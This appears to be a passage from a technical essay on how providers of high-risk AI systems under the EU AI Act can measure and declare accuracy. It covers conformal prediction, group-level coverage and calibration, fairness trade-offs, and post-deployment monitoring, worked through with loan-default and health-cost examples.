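Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, recommend conformal prediction as a tool for AI governance. Because the method guarantees its own accuracy, they judge performance by the size of the prediction sets or intervals, where smaller is better as long as coverage holds. They also advise developers to measure coverage despite the proof, because the data may not be exchangeable and the software may contain mistakes. In one experiment they describe, on estimating age from images of bones, the coverage of conformal intervals stayed close to the target levels, while a rival method's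 intervals covered far too many cases at some confidence levels and far too few at others.

Article 15(3) requires a level of accuracy as well as a metric. The 90% target is a setting, and measured coverage shows whether the method is working as intended but very little about how well the model forecasts claims. Interval width provides that information and distinguishes one provider's model from a competitor's. A declaration that gives coverage without width would probably fail the completeness requirement in Article 13(2).

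A useful declaration for the insurer's system would therefore include the target, the number of calibration customers, the coverage measured on separate test customers with its margin of error, and the average interval width in euros. If widths differ between customers, it should also include how much they vary. It should give the width that a constant forecast needs for the same coverage, just as a Brier score should be reported with the constant forecast's score. An average width of €5,000 is easier to judge if the insurer knows that a forecast without any customer information needs €11,600.

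Coverage and width don't show how far customers' claims fall outside their intervals, or on which side. In the small calibration set above, the 19th error was €6,800, and the interval would have been the same if that error had been €68,000. Medical costs have a long upper tail, so most of the misses will be expensive customers whose claims exceed the upper limit. The provider can address this imbalance by setting each limit separately. It sorts the overestimates and the underestimates as signed errors and picks the 951st of 1,000 for each side, so that on average at most 5% of customers fall beyond each limit.

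Another option is to declare an *interval score*, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the actual amount falls outside. If the amount for one customer in ten falls outside by an average of €2,000, the average miss across all customers is €200, and the score for intervals €5,000 wide is 5,000 + 20 × 200, or €9,000. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest forecasts, so a provider can't improve it by making intervals too narrow or too wide.

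### Yes-or-no outcomes

For a loan applicant, there are only four possible prediction sets: "will repay", "will default", both, or neither. The method is the same, except that the error for each calibration case is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave an applicant in the calibration data a 17% chance of default, the error is 0.83 if they defaulted and 0.17 if they repaid.

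Suppose the lender's provider uses 10,000 past applicants as its calibration set, and they defaulted at exactly the stated rates. The errors are 0.02 for 7,840 repayers, 0.17 for 1,660 repayers, 0.83 for 340 defaulters and 0.98 for 160 defaulters. For 90% coverage, the provider sets the threshold at the 9,001st smallest error, which is 0.17. An applicant's set includes any outcome whose error would be 0.17 or less, so every applicant's set contains only "will repay".

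The system therefore predicts repayment for all 10,000 applicants. Its 95% coverage is above target, but it covers none of the 500 defaulters. The constant model, which gives everyone a 5% chance of default, produces the same sets. With a target of 96%, the two models produce different sets. The lender's model gives both outcomes to the 17% group and "will repay" to the rest, for 98.4% coverage and an average of 1.2 outcomes per set. The constant model gives both outcomes to everyone and reaches 100%, so it has higher coverage even though it cannot tell applicants apart.

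Barber (2020) argues in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that coverage isn't a meaningful target when yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict. If an applicant's chance of default is well away from both 0% and 100%, the only set that reliably contains the outcome is often the one that includes both default and repayment. Estimating the probability of default is more useful, and the lender's model already does this.

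Prediction sets are also easy to misread. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient whose 95% prediction set contains two diseases, and they explain this as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. But the guarantee is only an average over patients. In the lender's case, the 90% set for an applicant with a 17% score contains only "will repay", which is right for 83% of such applicants. Instructions that stated 90% certainty for each applicant would be wrong about the group that matters most to the lender.

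### Class-conditional conformal prediction

*Class-conditional* (or Mondrian) conformal prediction deals with the missing defaulters by setting a separate threshold for each outcome. The provider sorts the errors of past defaulters and picks a threshold from them, then does the same for past repayers. A new applicant's set includes "will default" if that label's error is within the defaulters' threshold, and "will repay" if that label's error is within the repayers' threshold. By the same rank argument as before, the set contains the right answer for at least 90% of future defaulters and at least 90% of future repayers, on average.

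This makes coverage close to an error rate. If the lender automatically approves only applicants whose prediction set contains just "will repay", it will approve at most 10% of defaulters on average, which puts a ceiling on the false negative rate for automatic approvals.

Two studies from 2026, both aiming for 90% coverage, show how large the difference can be. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) tested both methods on four collections of molecules, using a random forest and ten random splits of each collection. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) ran seven kinds of model on 15 public data sets, including one of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan.

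| Data | Share of cases in the rarer class | Rarer class covered, ordinary method | Rarer class covered, class-conditional method | Average set size, ordinary and class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibitors | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 and 1.23 |
| Entry of drugs into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 and 1.26 |
| Toxicity in cell tests | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 and 1.49 |
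| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 and 1.75 |
| Credit card default, Taiwan | 22% | 57.7% | 90.3% | Not stated |
| Average of the 15 data sets | 0.17% to 30% | 30.5% | 92.2% | 1.04 and 1.36 |

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov explain the pattern with simple arithmetic. Overall coverage is a weighted average, so if the common class is three times as large as the rare one, each extra point of coverage for the common class allows a three-point shortfall for the rare one. For drugs that enter the brain, the common class was 8.1 points above target and 3.26 times as large, which implies a shortfall of about 26 points, close to the 25 they measured. In the lender's case, repayers are 5 points above the overall coverage of 95% and outnumber defaulters 19 to 1, so defaulters fall 95 points short.

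The models on the brain data were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of only 0.04 to 0.10, but ordinary conformal prediction still left a third of the rare class uncovered. A provider therefore can't use a calibration result as evidence that its prediction sets cover defaulters, or use coverage as evidence that its model is calibrated.

The cost of the class-conditional method is larger sets. On the clinical trial data, most compounds received both labels, which tells a chemist nothing. The lender would fare worse. Its defaulters' threshold is the 451st smallest of 500 errors, which is 0.98, and its repayers' threshold is 0.17. Both outcomes pass for everybody, so the system covers 100% of defaulters and repayers by refusing to commit itself on anyone. A model with only two scores is an extreme case, but ties between scores can cause trouble in real models too. When Singh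 and colleagues first corrected the models' probabilities by isotonic regression, which gives many cases the same score, their table shows the share of cases without a single clear answer rising from 26% to 41% for random forests and similar models. (Their text describes a fall.)

Singh and colleagues propose sending the unclear cases to a human reviewer, which would be 38.3% of all cases with the plain class-conditional method. They set the cost of a missed positive case at ten times that of a false alarm, and the cost of a review at half that of a false alarm. A version of the method that also weighs these costs averaged 0.313 per case, against 0.510 for a well-chosen threshold without reviews. On the Taiwanese data, the saving was only 13.6%. These results assume that reviewers are always right, but they find that some saving remains if reviewers err in fewer than 18% of cases. A provider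 who declares coverage for a system like this should also declare the share of cases the system leaves undecided, because the lender has to pay somebody to decide them.

Separate thresholds also need enough cases of each class. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) states that thresholds for rare classes are noisy and often lead to oversized sets. The standard deviation of the actual coverage of defaulters is 1.3 percentage points with 500 past defaulters and 4.1 points with 50. The provider can calculate separate thresholds for groups of people in the same way, but faces the same shortage of data.

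### Conformal risk control

A lender usually cares more about a particular kind of error than about coverage. In *Conformal risk control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction amounts to choosing the narrowest intervals whose miss rate on the calibration set is slightly below the target. The margin is needed because the new case might be a miss. They extend this reasoning to any loss that has a known maximum and never increases as the system becomes more cautious.

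The provider adds up the losses on the *n* calibration cases, adds the maximum possible loss for the new case, and divides by *n* + 1. It then picks the least cautious setting that keeps the result within the limit. The new case's loss can't exceed the maximum, and by exchangeability it is the same on average as the loss on the other cases, so its expected loss is also within the limit.

To limit the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, the provider uses only past defaulters and counts a loss of 1 for each one the threshold lets through. A 10% threshold lets through 160 of 500 past defaulters, so the calculation gives (160 + 1)/501, or 32.1%. The provider can therefore guarantee that, on average, the lender will approve no more than 35% of future defaulters. The provider can't guarantee 30% unless the lender refuses everybody, because the model has no score between 2% and 17%.

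Of the conformal methods, this one comes closest to the Act's accuracy duty, since it bounds a false negative rate at a stated threshold. But the provider again chooses the limit, and a poor model can meet it by turning away more people. The 35% guarantee doesn't reflect the 1,660 good borrowers whom the lender would refuse. The false positive rate has the same role here as the width of an interval, and the provider has to declare both.

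The loss can also be an amount of money. The health insurer might want the average excess of claims over the upper limit to stay below €200 per customer, counting at most €10,000 for any one customer. With 1,000 calibration customers, the provider would raise the upper limit until the average excess in the calibration set fell to about €190. The basic method requires that more caution never increase the loss, so it doesn't suit every metric. For example, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid can rise or fall as the lender becomes stricter.

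### Venn-Abers intervals

Some software puts an interval around the probability itself, such as 15% to 19% instead of 17%. The calibrated_explanations library does this with the *Venn-Abers* method. The method adds a new applicant to the calibration set as a repayer, recalculates the default rates by isotonic regression, and reads off the rate for that applicant's score. Then it does the same with the applicant as a defaulter. The two rates are the ends of the interval.

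The calibration set contains 2,000 people with the same 17% score as the applicant, and 340 of them defaulted. The default rate is 340/2,001 if the applicant is counted as repaying and 341/2,001 if counted as defaulting, so the interval runs from 16.99% to 17.04%. With 200 such people and 34 defaults, it would run from 16.9% to 17.4%.

The method guarantees that one of the two rates, the one calculated with the applicant's true outcome, is perfectly calibrated. Nobody knows which one that is until the loan ends, but this hardly matters if the two are close together. Like the conformal guarantee, this one requires only exchangeability.

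A Venn-Abers interval of 16.99% to 17.04% doesn't mean that the applicant's true chance of default is probably between those figures. If the 2,000 applicants consist of 1,000 with a 30% chance and 1,000 with a 4% chance, the interval doesn't contain the true chance for any of them. It also isn't the margin of error for the group, which would be 1.6 percentage points either way. The guide says these intervals have a coverage guarantee, and its sample code for measuring coverage sets a 90% confidence level, but Venn-Abers has no confidence level to set.

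A narrow Venn-Abers interval mainly shows that the calibration set contained many people with similar scores. The guide's sample code sends a case to a human if its interval is more than 25 percentage points wide or crosses 50%. For a model like the lender's, the width rule would apply only if the calibration set had at most two people with the applicant's score.

### Intervals for a true probability

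Barber proved that if any method makes no assumptions about the data and gives each applicant an interval that contains their true chance of default 90% of the time, its intervals must usually be too wide to be useful.

The theorem applies to populations in which every exact combination of characteristics has zero probability, as when income and debts can take any value. If a method's intervals contain the true probability at least 90% of the time for every possible population, they must also contain the outcome itself at least 90% of the time. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so the interval for a typical applicant must include 0 or 1.

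If 5% of applicants default, every applicant may have had a 5% chance of default, or 5% may have been certain to default and the rest certain to repay. The provider sees each combination of characteristics only once, with one outcome, so it can't tell from the data which is true. An interval for an applicant's probability of default that has to be right in either case must allow for 0%, 5% and 100%.

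Barber also calculated the minimum average length. If everyone's true chance of default is 5%, a method with 90% coverage must produce intervals at least 25 percentage points long on average. For the lender's applicants, with true chances of 17% and 2%, the minimum is about 19 points, which is more than the 15 points between the two scores. These minimums don't shrink as the provider collects more data.

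The problem may be worse for forecasts of amounts. Barber argues that if an amount has no upper limit, an assumption-free interval for its expected value must have infinite average length, because an extremely rare and extremely large claim could change the expected value without ever appearing in the data. The health insurer can have a conformal interval for a customer's actual claims next year, but it needs further assumptions to have one for the customer's expected claims, on which it bases the premium.

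Such assumptions are often reasonable. If people with similar incomes and debts have similar chances of default, the provider can pool them and produce much shorter intervals. It can also aim only for calibration. The theorem does not apply to calibration, because calibration concerns the average within a score group. But if the provider claims in its file to give each individual's true risk within a narrow margin and without assumptions, an assessor can conclude that the claim is wrong without looking at the data.

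### Adding up intervals to get a margin of error

The declared accuracy figure needs its own margin of error. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest complementing bootstrapping by aggregating the conformal intervals for individual predictions across the test set, to find the uncertainty of the overall measured performance. They don't specify how to aggregate the intervals.

Averaging the interval widths measures how unpredictable individual claims are, which more testing doesn't change. Suppose the health insurer's system is off by €1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of €1,500 between customers, as in the small calibration set above. With 1,000 test customers, the 95% margin for the average error is 1.96 × 1,500/√1,000, or about €93, and with 100,000 it falls to about €9. The intervals are €5,000 wide in both cases.

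The provider can calculate the average error on the test set exactly, because it already knows the actual claims of every test customer. Using the intervals to work out the best and worst possible performance would be less precise. If each customer's claims lie within €2,500 of the forecast, for example, the average error could be anywhere between zero and €2,500. The provider still doesn't know how far the test customers differ from the wider population, and the intervals contain no information about that.

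In the lender's case, the aggregate would be misleading. Every applicant's 90% prediction set contains only one outcome, which suggests complete confidence, but the 32% false negative rate has a margin of about 4 points.

A provider can describe the system's predictive uncertainty in aggregate by declaring average interval width and measured coverage as metrics. Each metric then needs a margin of error, which the provider can get by bootstrapping the test customers.

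Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, make the same distinction. Their "compliance score" is a statistical composite of accuracy, explainability and robustness measures, and no authority has adopted a passing level for it. They considered conformal methods for its margin of error but rejected them because a conformal set concerns a new case, whereas the score summarises a finished test. They instead used a *paired bootstrap*, which resamples the test cases and recalculates all three measures on each resample.

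The pairing matters because measures computed on the same test set tend to rise and fall together. On German credit data with 300 test applicants, the correlation between the accuracy and explainability measures was about 0.29 for both models tested. In simulations with known true values and between 100 and 800 test cases, 95% intervals from the paired bootstrap contained the true score 94.1% to 97.1% of the time, while intervals that treated the three measures as independent contained it 80.2% to 99.8% of the time. A provider that combines several metrics from one test set into a single pass mark should therefore resample them together.

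## Reporting accuracy for groups and specific persons

The Act requires a breakdown of accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons" in two places, the technical documentation (Annex IV(3)) and the instructions for use (Article 13(3)(b)(v)). An overall figure can't meet either duty, because it can be correct even when accuracy is poor for some of the people included.

Suppose the health insurer's 90% intervals contain the actual cost for 92% of customers in a group that makes up 80% of the total, and for 82% of the remaining customers. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 82% = 90%. The provider's declared figure would be true, but customers in the smaller group would be more than twice as likely as the others to have costs outside their interval (18% versus 8%).

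### Individuals or identifiable groups

How finely a provider must break down its accuracy figures depends on what "specific persons" means. Frohnapfel and colleagues think the phrase covers individuals. They read Articles 11, 13 and 15 together: Article 15 sets the duty to be accurate, and Articles 11 and 13 identify the people for whom the provider must assess accuracy. They also appeal to the interests of the people affected, arguing that a rejected job applicant gains little from a system's high average accuracy if another model, equally accurate overall, would have invited them to an interview.

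The paper's quotations of both provisions replace "or groups of persons" with an ellipsis, so the Act supports the paper's argument less than they suggest. Under the full wording, a provider can argue that reporting on groups is enough.

On the narrower reading, the phrase means identifiable groups, such as applicants under 25. The provider writes both documents before it knows who will apply for a loan, so it can describe the kinds of people on whom lenders will use the system but not the individuals. Frohnapfel and colleagues concede that the Act gives no criteria for selecting individuals, and they question whether a provider's assessment of individuals makes sense when another company will use the system. Also, someone who takes out one loan either repays it or defaults, and that single outcome can't show how accurate the system is for that person.

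Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues paraphrase Annex IV as requiring accuracy levels for "relevant persons or groups", which leaves the question open. Courts usually assume that each word in a law has a purpose, so a reading that gives "persons" no meaning would be unattractive. The word applies naturally to systems that make many predictions about the same person. An insulin pump, for example, might forecast one patient's blood sugar hundreds of times a week, and its maker could report how much the error varied from patient to patient in a trial. For one-off decisions such as loans, the narrower reading seems more convincing.

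### The conflict ratio

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a measure for individuals that doesn't require repeated outcomes. It uses predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between models of similar overall accuracy. The provider finds its most accurate model and collects others whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of that model's. For each person, the provider then counts how many of these models produce each output. The *conflict ratio* is the share of models in the minority, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. If 150 of 200 models would approve an applicant and 50 would refuse, the ratio is 0.25.

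They suggest that providers supply a tool for calculating this ratio and that deployers have a human examine cases with high ratios. They acknowledge that the second suggestion goes beyond deployers' current duties.

Finding every model of similar accuracy is usually impossible, so the researchers tested whether a small collection would be enough. In their synthetic experiment, half the data points belonged to a middle cluster with random labels, and the other half to two clusters that each had a single label. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 0.5 in the middle cluster and 0 elsewhere. They trained 10,000 decision trees with varied settings on the same 8,000 points, and these trees agreed far too often about the middle cluster. A set of just 200 trees came close to the correct ratios when each tree was trained on its own random sample of 800 points, drawn with replacement.

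They found the same pattern in Californian census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a job. They compared six ways of building a collection of 253 trees, with 7,000 training cases per tree in most of them. Varying only the trees' settings revealed the fewest people with conflicting predictions, and random resampling was among the best methods for finding them. In a further test on data about US defendants, 48% of people would get a different prediction from at least one of 500 trees. A complete search found more than two million trees and raised the share to 52%.

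Frohnapfel and colleagues prefer this approach to uncertainty estimates because it works with any kind of model, requires only retraining, and is easy to explain. It can also reveal conflicts between models that are all calibrated. A critic could answer that calibration methods and conformal prediction also work with any model, and compare predictions with outcomes. The conflict ratio for a new applicant uses no outcomes, so it measures how stable a decision is rather than how accurate. If all 200 models give an applicant a 17% chance of default and the lender refuses everyone above 10%, the ratio is zero, but 83% of such applicants would have repaid. In the synthetic experiment, a single calibrated model would have identified the same uncertain cluster by giving its members probabilities near 50%.

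The result also depends on the margin, meaning how much less accurate than the best model a model can be and still be included. In the census experiment, the best tree was right 77.6% of the time, and always guessing the more common answer would have been right 53% of the time. The collection included any tree above 67.6%, so some of the disagreement came from noticeably worse models. With the lender's data, approving everyone is right for 95% of applicants, so a ten-point margin would set the cutoff at 85%. That would exclude the more useful policy of refusing the 17% group, which is right for about 82%. The researchers avoided this problem by balancing their data sets, and they note that providers can use other performance metrics.

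According to the paper, a conflict ratio of zero can also mean that the collection isn't varied enough. The ratio is a reasonable addition to a provider's file, particularly for showing which refusals depend on arbitrary choices in training, but it can't replace error rates for groups.

### Why no method covers every individual

A provider could avoid choosing groups if it could guarantee 90% coverage for each customer, whatever their characteristics. Without assumptions about the data, no method can do this with intervals narrow enough to be useful. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) gives an early version of this result, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* has a short proof. Like Barber's theorem on true probabilities, the result applies when no exact combination of characteristics repeats.

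For any customer's age, income and medical history, and any cost, such as €5 million, we can imagine a second population that is the same as the real one, except that one person in a million has exactly those characteristics and exactly that cost. Everyone in the second population with those characteristics costs €5 million, so a method with the guarantee must include that amount in their interval at least 90% of the time.

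The provider can't tell which population it has. If it has data on 1,000 past customers, a sample that size from the second population would have only a 0.1% chance of including one of the added people. Without one, the sample looks just like a sample from the real population, so the method must treat it the same way. The interval must therefore include €5 million at least 89.9% of the time in the real population too, and making the added people rarer brings that figure up to 90%. The same reasoning applies to €50 million or any other amount, so the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

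In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) examined a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way for the provider to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall, so that at most 1% of customers fall outside their intervals. Even if all of them belonged to one group containing a tenth of the population, the intervals would still cover 90% of that group.

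The paper proves that no method can produce substantially shorter intervals on average. If forecast errors followed the same bell curve for everyone, raising coverage from 90% to 99% would widen the intervals by 57%. Medical costs have a longer tail, so the increase would probably be larger.

Promising coverage for every possible group requires such wide intervals because those groups include very contrived ones. If no two customers share the same combination of characteristics, some description will always pick out just those whose costs turned out to be extreme, and the intervals would have to cover most of them too. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats such results as fundamental limits on what is possible without assumptions.

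### Coverage for groups chosen in advance

The provider can guarantee coverage for groups it names beforehand. The simplest way is to run conformal prediction separately for each group, using only that group's calibration cases. For the insurer, this would narrow the larger group's intervals slightly and widen the smaller group's, so that both had 90% coverage on average. The provider should then declare the interval width for each group, because its forecasts can be much less precise for one group even when coverage is equal.

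Calibrating each group separately doesn't work well when groups overlap, as women and people over 65 do. If the provider divides customers into every combination, the groups soon become too small. Two sexes, five age bands and 27 nationalities make 270 combinations, so 1,000 calibration customers would give an average of fewer than four per combination. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine.

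Barber and colleagues suggest a method for overlapping groups that calculates the margin needed for each group a customer belongs to and uses the largest. This guarantees coverage for every named group above a chosen size, but the intervals can be much wider than necessary, and a long list of groups may make them impractical to calculate.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers a more efficient solution based on quantile regression. Here, the regression estimates the level that 90% of errors stay below, given a customer's groups. A 70-year-old woman's margin might be a base amount plus adjustments for women and for people over 65. Each calibration customer therefore helps set the margins for several groups. The method also includes the new customer in the calculation, trying the possible values of their unknown error, which preserves the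 exchangeability argument behind ordinary conformal prediction.

For a 90% target, the method guarantees that average coverage in each group is at least 90% and at most

90% + (number of groups) / ((*n* + 1) × group's share of the population),

where *n* is the number of calibration cases. With 20 groups and 1,000 cases, the upper limit is 94% for a group containing half the population. For a group containing 5% of the population, the formula gives 130%, so it doesn't rule out intervals wide enough to cover everyone. A randomised version gives exactly 90% coverage in every group, but two identical customers can then receive different intervals.

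Gibbs and colleagues tested their method on forecasts of violent crime rates in US communities, using 650 communities for calibration and 694 for testing. They designed the test to guarantee coverage when communities were weighted by their Black, White, Hispanic or Asian population shares. The method reached the 90% target under all four weightings, whereas ordinary conformal prediction reached it only on the unweighted average. The researchers did not include a guarantee by age or income, and the method's estimates showed that coverage would be too low in older communities and too high in rich ones. A provider could use such estimates to disclose where coverage is likely to fall short.

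### Multicalibration

Stated probabilities can be checked by group in much the same way. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a long list, including overlapping groups. Among applicants under 25 with a 17% score, about 17% should default, and the same should hold for women, for each neighbourhood, and for every other group on the list. A weaker standard, *multi-accuracy*, requires only that the average prediction for each group be right.

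To achieve multicalibration, the provider checks each combination of group and score. If the observed default rate differs from the stated rate by more than a chosen tolerance, the provider changes those applicants' scores to the observed rate and checks again. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of applicants affected times the square of the gap. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop.

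Suppose half of the lender's 17% group comes from a neighbourhood with a 30% default rate and half from one with a 4% rate, matching the detailed model's figures. Checking each neighbourhood separately reveals a gap of 13 percentage points in both. Correcting both gaps lowers the Brier score by 0.2 × 0.13², or about 0.0034, to the detailed model's 0.0405.

The check works only if neighbourhood is on the list. If the two sets of applicants differ in a way that nobody recorded, a multicalibrated model can still give them all 17%.

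### Equal calibration with unequal error rates

A model that is calibrated in every group can still make very different mistakes in each. Suppose the original 10,000 applicants form one group, in which 2,000 score 17% and 8,000 score 2%. In a second group of 10,000, 6,000 score 17% and 4,000 score 2%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the lender refuses everyone who scores 10% or more.

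| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Overall default rate | 5% | 11% |
| Default rate among applicants scoring 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Default rate among applicants scoring 2% | 2% | 2% |
| False positive rate (good borrowers refused) | 17.5% | 56% |
| False negative rate (defaulters approved) | 32% | 7% |
| Average score of people who repay | 4.6% | 10.4% |
| Average score of people who default | 12.2% | 15.9% |

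In the second group, the lender refuses 4,980 of the 8,900 people who would have repaid. If a provider declared only that its model was calibrated in both groups, the declaration would be true but would omit these refusals.

Two results show that better modelling can't generally remove the conflict. Both grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The score's developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

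Chouldechova's result links the error rates by simple counting. If *p* is a group's default rate and *v* is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate).

In the example, *v* is 17% in both groups, but *p* is 5% in one and 11% in the other. The two groups therefore can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the lender refuses nobody.

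Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result that doesn't depend on a threshold. Let *x* be the average score of people who repay and *y* the average score of people who default. If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its default rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). If two groups have the same *x* and the same *y*, they must have the same default rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone who repays scores 0% and everyone who defaults scores 100%.

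The lender could equalise the false positive rates by treating the groups differently. If it refused only about 31% of the second group's applicants with a 17% score, chosen by lottery, that group's false positive rate would fall to 17.5%. But it would then approve 71% of the group's defaulters, compared with 32% in the first group.

The Act doesn't specify which of these quantities should be equal. Annex IV(3) requires the provider to report accuracy for groups, and Article 10 requires it to look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. For a system that helps lenders approve or refuse applicants, the declaration should therefore give calibration results and both error rates for each relevant group, along with the overall default rates, which explain much of the difference between groups.

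### Small groups

Figures for small groups can be too uncertain to support any conclusion. If a group has 300 test applicants and 5% of them default, its false negative rate depends on only 15 people. An estimate of 32% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way. A provider that observes 82% coverage in a group needs about 90 test customers from that group to show that coverage is clearly below 90%.

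Leaving out small groups would hide the people the provider knows least about. It is better to report each group's number of cases and margin of error, and to say when the data can't show whether the system works for a group. The provider can also collect extra cases from that group, as long as it weights them correctly when calculating overall figures.

Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. If a provider tests 20 independent groups at the usual 95% confidence level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have a problem when none does. The provider should choose the groups before testing and use a stricter confidence level for each. Testing 20 groups at 99.75% confidence keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

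### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To compare groups, the provider has to know who belongs to them. Age and sex are ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the *special categories of personal data* that EU law normally forbids organisations to process. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a to the Act, which makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. According to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and the exception applies "when strictly necessary".

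The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) indicates that Article 4a replaces Article 10(5). The exception, previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, now also covers deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of other systems, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which predates the final text. Under the old rule, a provider had to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once it had corrected the bias. It would be sensible to plan for the same safeguards now.

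The exception doesn't help if nobody has recorded the information. A lender may never have asked applicants about their ethnic origin, so the provider might have to ask volunteers to disclose theirs and consider whether the volunteers resemble other applicants.

Correcting a difference in coverage can require more data than measuring it. The provider can test coverage by ethnic origin on one set of past customers. But giving each ethnic group its own interval width would require the ethnic origin of every new customer. The method of Gibbs and colleagues and the corrections used in multicalibration have the same requirement if ethnic origin defines the groups. An exceptional permission to correct bias probably doesn't extend to such routine use. A provider that can't lawfully correct a group's shortfall in this way may therefore have to declare it and look for other improvements, such as better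 training data.

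## Keeping the declared accuracy true after deployment

An accuracy test measures how well a system performs on past cases. If the provider of the loan-default model tests it in 2027 on loans from earlier years, a lender who uses it in 2029 will have different applicants and perhaps a different economy. The Act covers that later period too, because the instructions must give the accuracy that "can be expected" and Article 15(1) requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle.

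To support its forecast, a provider with ten years of loan data could train the model on the first five years, test it separately on each of the last five, and declare its accuracy in the worst year alongside the average. It could also quantify how the circumstances it has to disclose would affect accuracy, for example by warning that if default rates double, the stated probabilities will be half the true ones. *Article 13* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act also requires the instructions to give the system's expected lifetime and any necessary maintenance, including its frequency, so they should say if the model needs recalibrating every year.

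The Act doesn't define how much accuracy may vary before performance stops being consistent. On AESIA's reading, the system must stay above minimum levels that the provider set in advance. If the provider can't guarantee those levels, it must supply a way to alert a person that the system needs supervision. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the provider is responsible only for uses it can reasonably foresee. A recession is foreseeable, but a lender's use of a credit card model to score farm loans probably isn't.

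### A fault that AUROC does not show

Suppose a recession doubles the default rate in both of the lender's score groups. The applicants' scores stay the same because their recorded characteristics haven't changed.

| | In testing | After defaults double |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance of default | 5% | 5% |
| Observed default rate | 5% | 10% |
| Default rate at a score of 17% | 17% | 34% |
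| Default rate at a score of 2% | 2% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| False negative rate at a 10% threshold | 32% | 32% |
| False positive rate at a 10% threshold | 17.5% | 14.7% |
| Brier score | 0.0439 | 0.0817 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast at the observed rate | 0.0475 | 0.0900 |
| Coverage of the 90% prediction sets | 95% | 90% |

The false negative rate stays the same because defaults have doubled on both sides of the threshold. AUROC and the false positive rate improve slightly. But the lender approved 8,000 people expecting 160 defaults, and gets 320. If the provider had declared and monitored only AUROC and the error rates, neither company would see anything wrong in those figures.

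Some other figures are also misleading. The model's lead over the constant forecast grows from 0.0036 to 0.0083, and coverage falls exactly to its target. The clearest sign of trouble is the gap between stated and observed default rates, which now averages 5 percentage points. The fictional provider in AESIA's complaints example, which tracks AUROC throughout the system's life, would miss a fault like this one.

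This is the best argument for including calibration in the declaration, and also a reason to distrust a calibration result that nobody has updated since the system went on sale.

### Who has to monitor the system

Article 72 requires every provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy. The technical documentation must include a monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for this plan, only three months before the duties begin for Annex III uses.

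The provider often lacks the data it needs because the lender holds the repayment records. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider. A provider can therefore use the instructions to specify which outcomes lenders should record. But a bank can fulfil its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, which may not oblige it to send repayment data to the provider. Securing the data by contract would be safer for the provider.

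Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a model that predicts default within a year, since the lender would delete the score before learning the outcome. (Financial institutions keep their logs under the documentation rules of financial services law.)

If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. Poor calibration alone won't always pose such a danger, but it might if it led the lender to refuse many creditworthy people from one ethnic group.

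### How coverage is lost

If hospital prices rise after calibration, new customers' errors will tend to rank near the top of the calibration errors, instead of being equally likely to take any rank. In the health insurer's small calibration set, the margin of €2,400 covers 18 of the 19 errors. If every error were 50% larger, the same margin would cover only 16.

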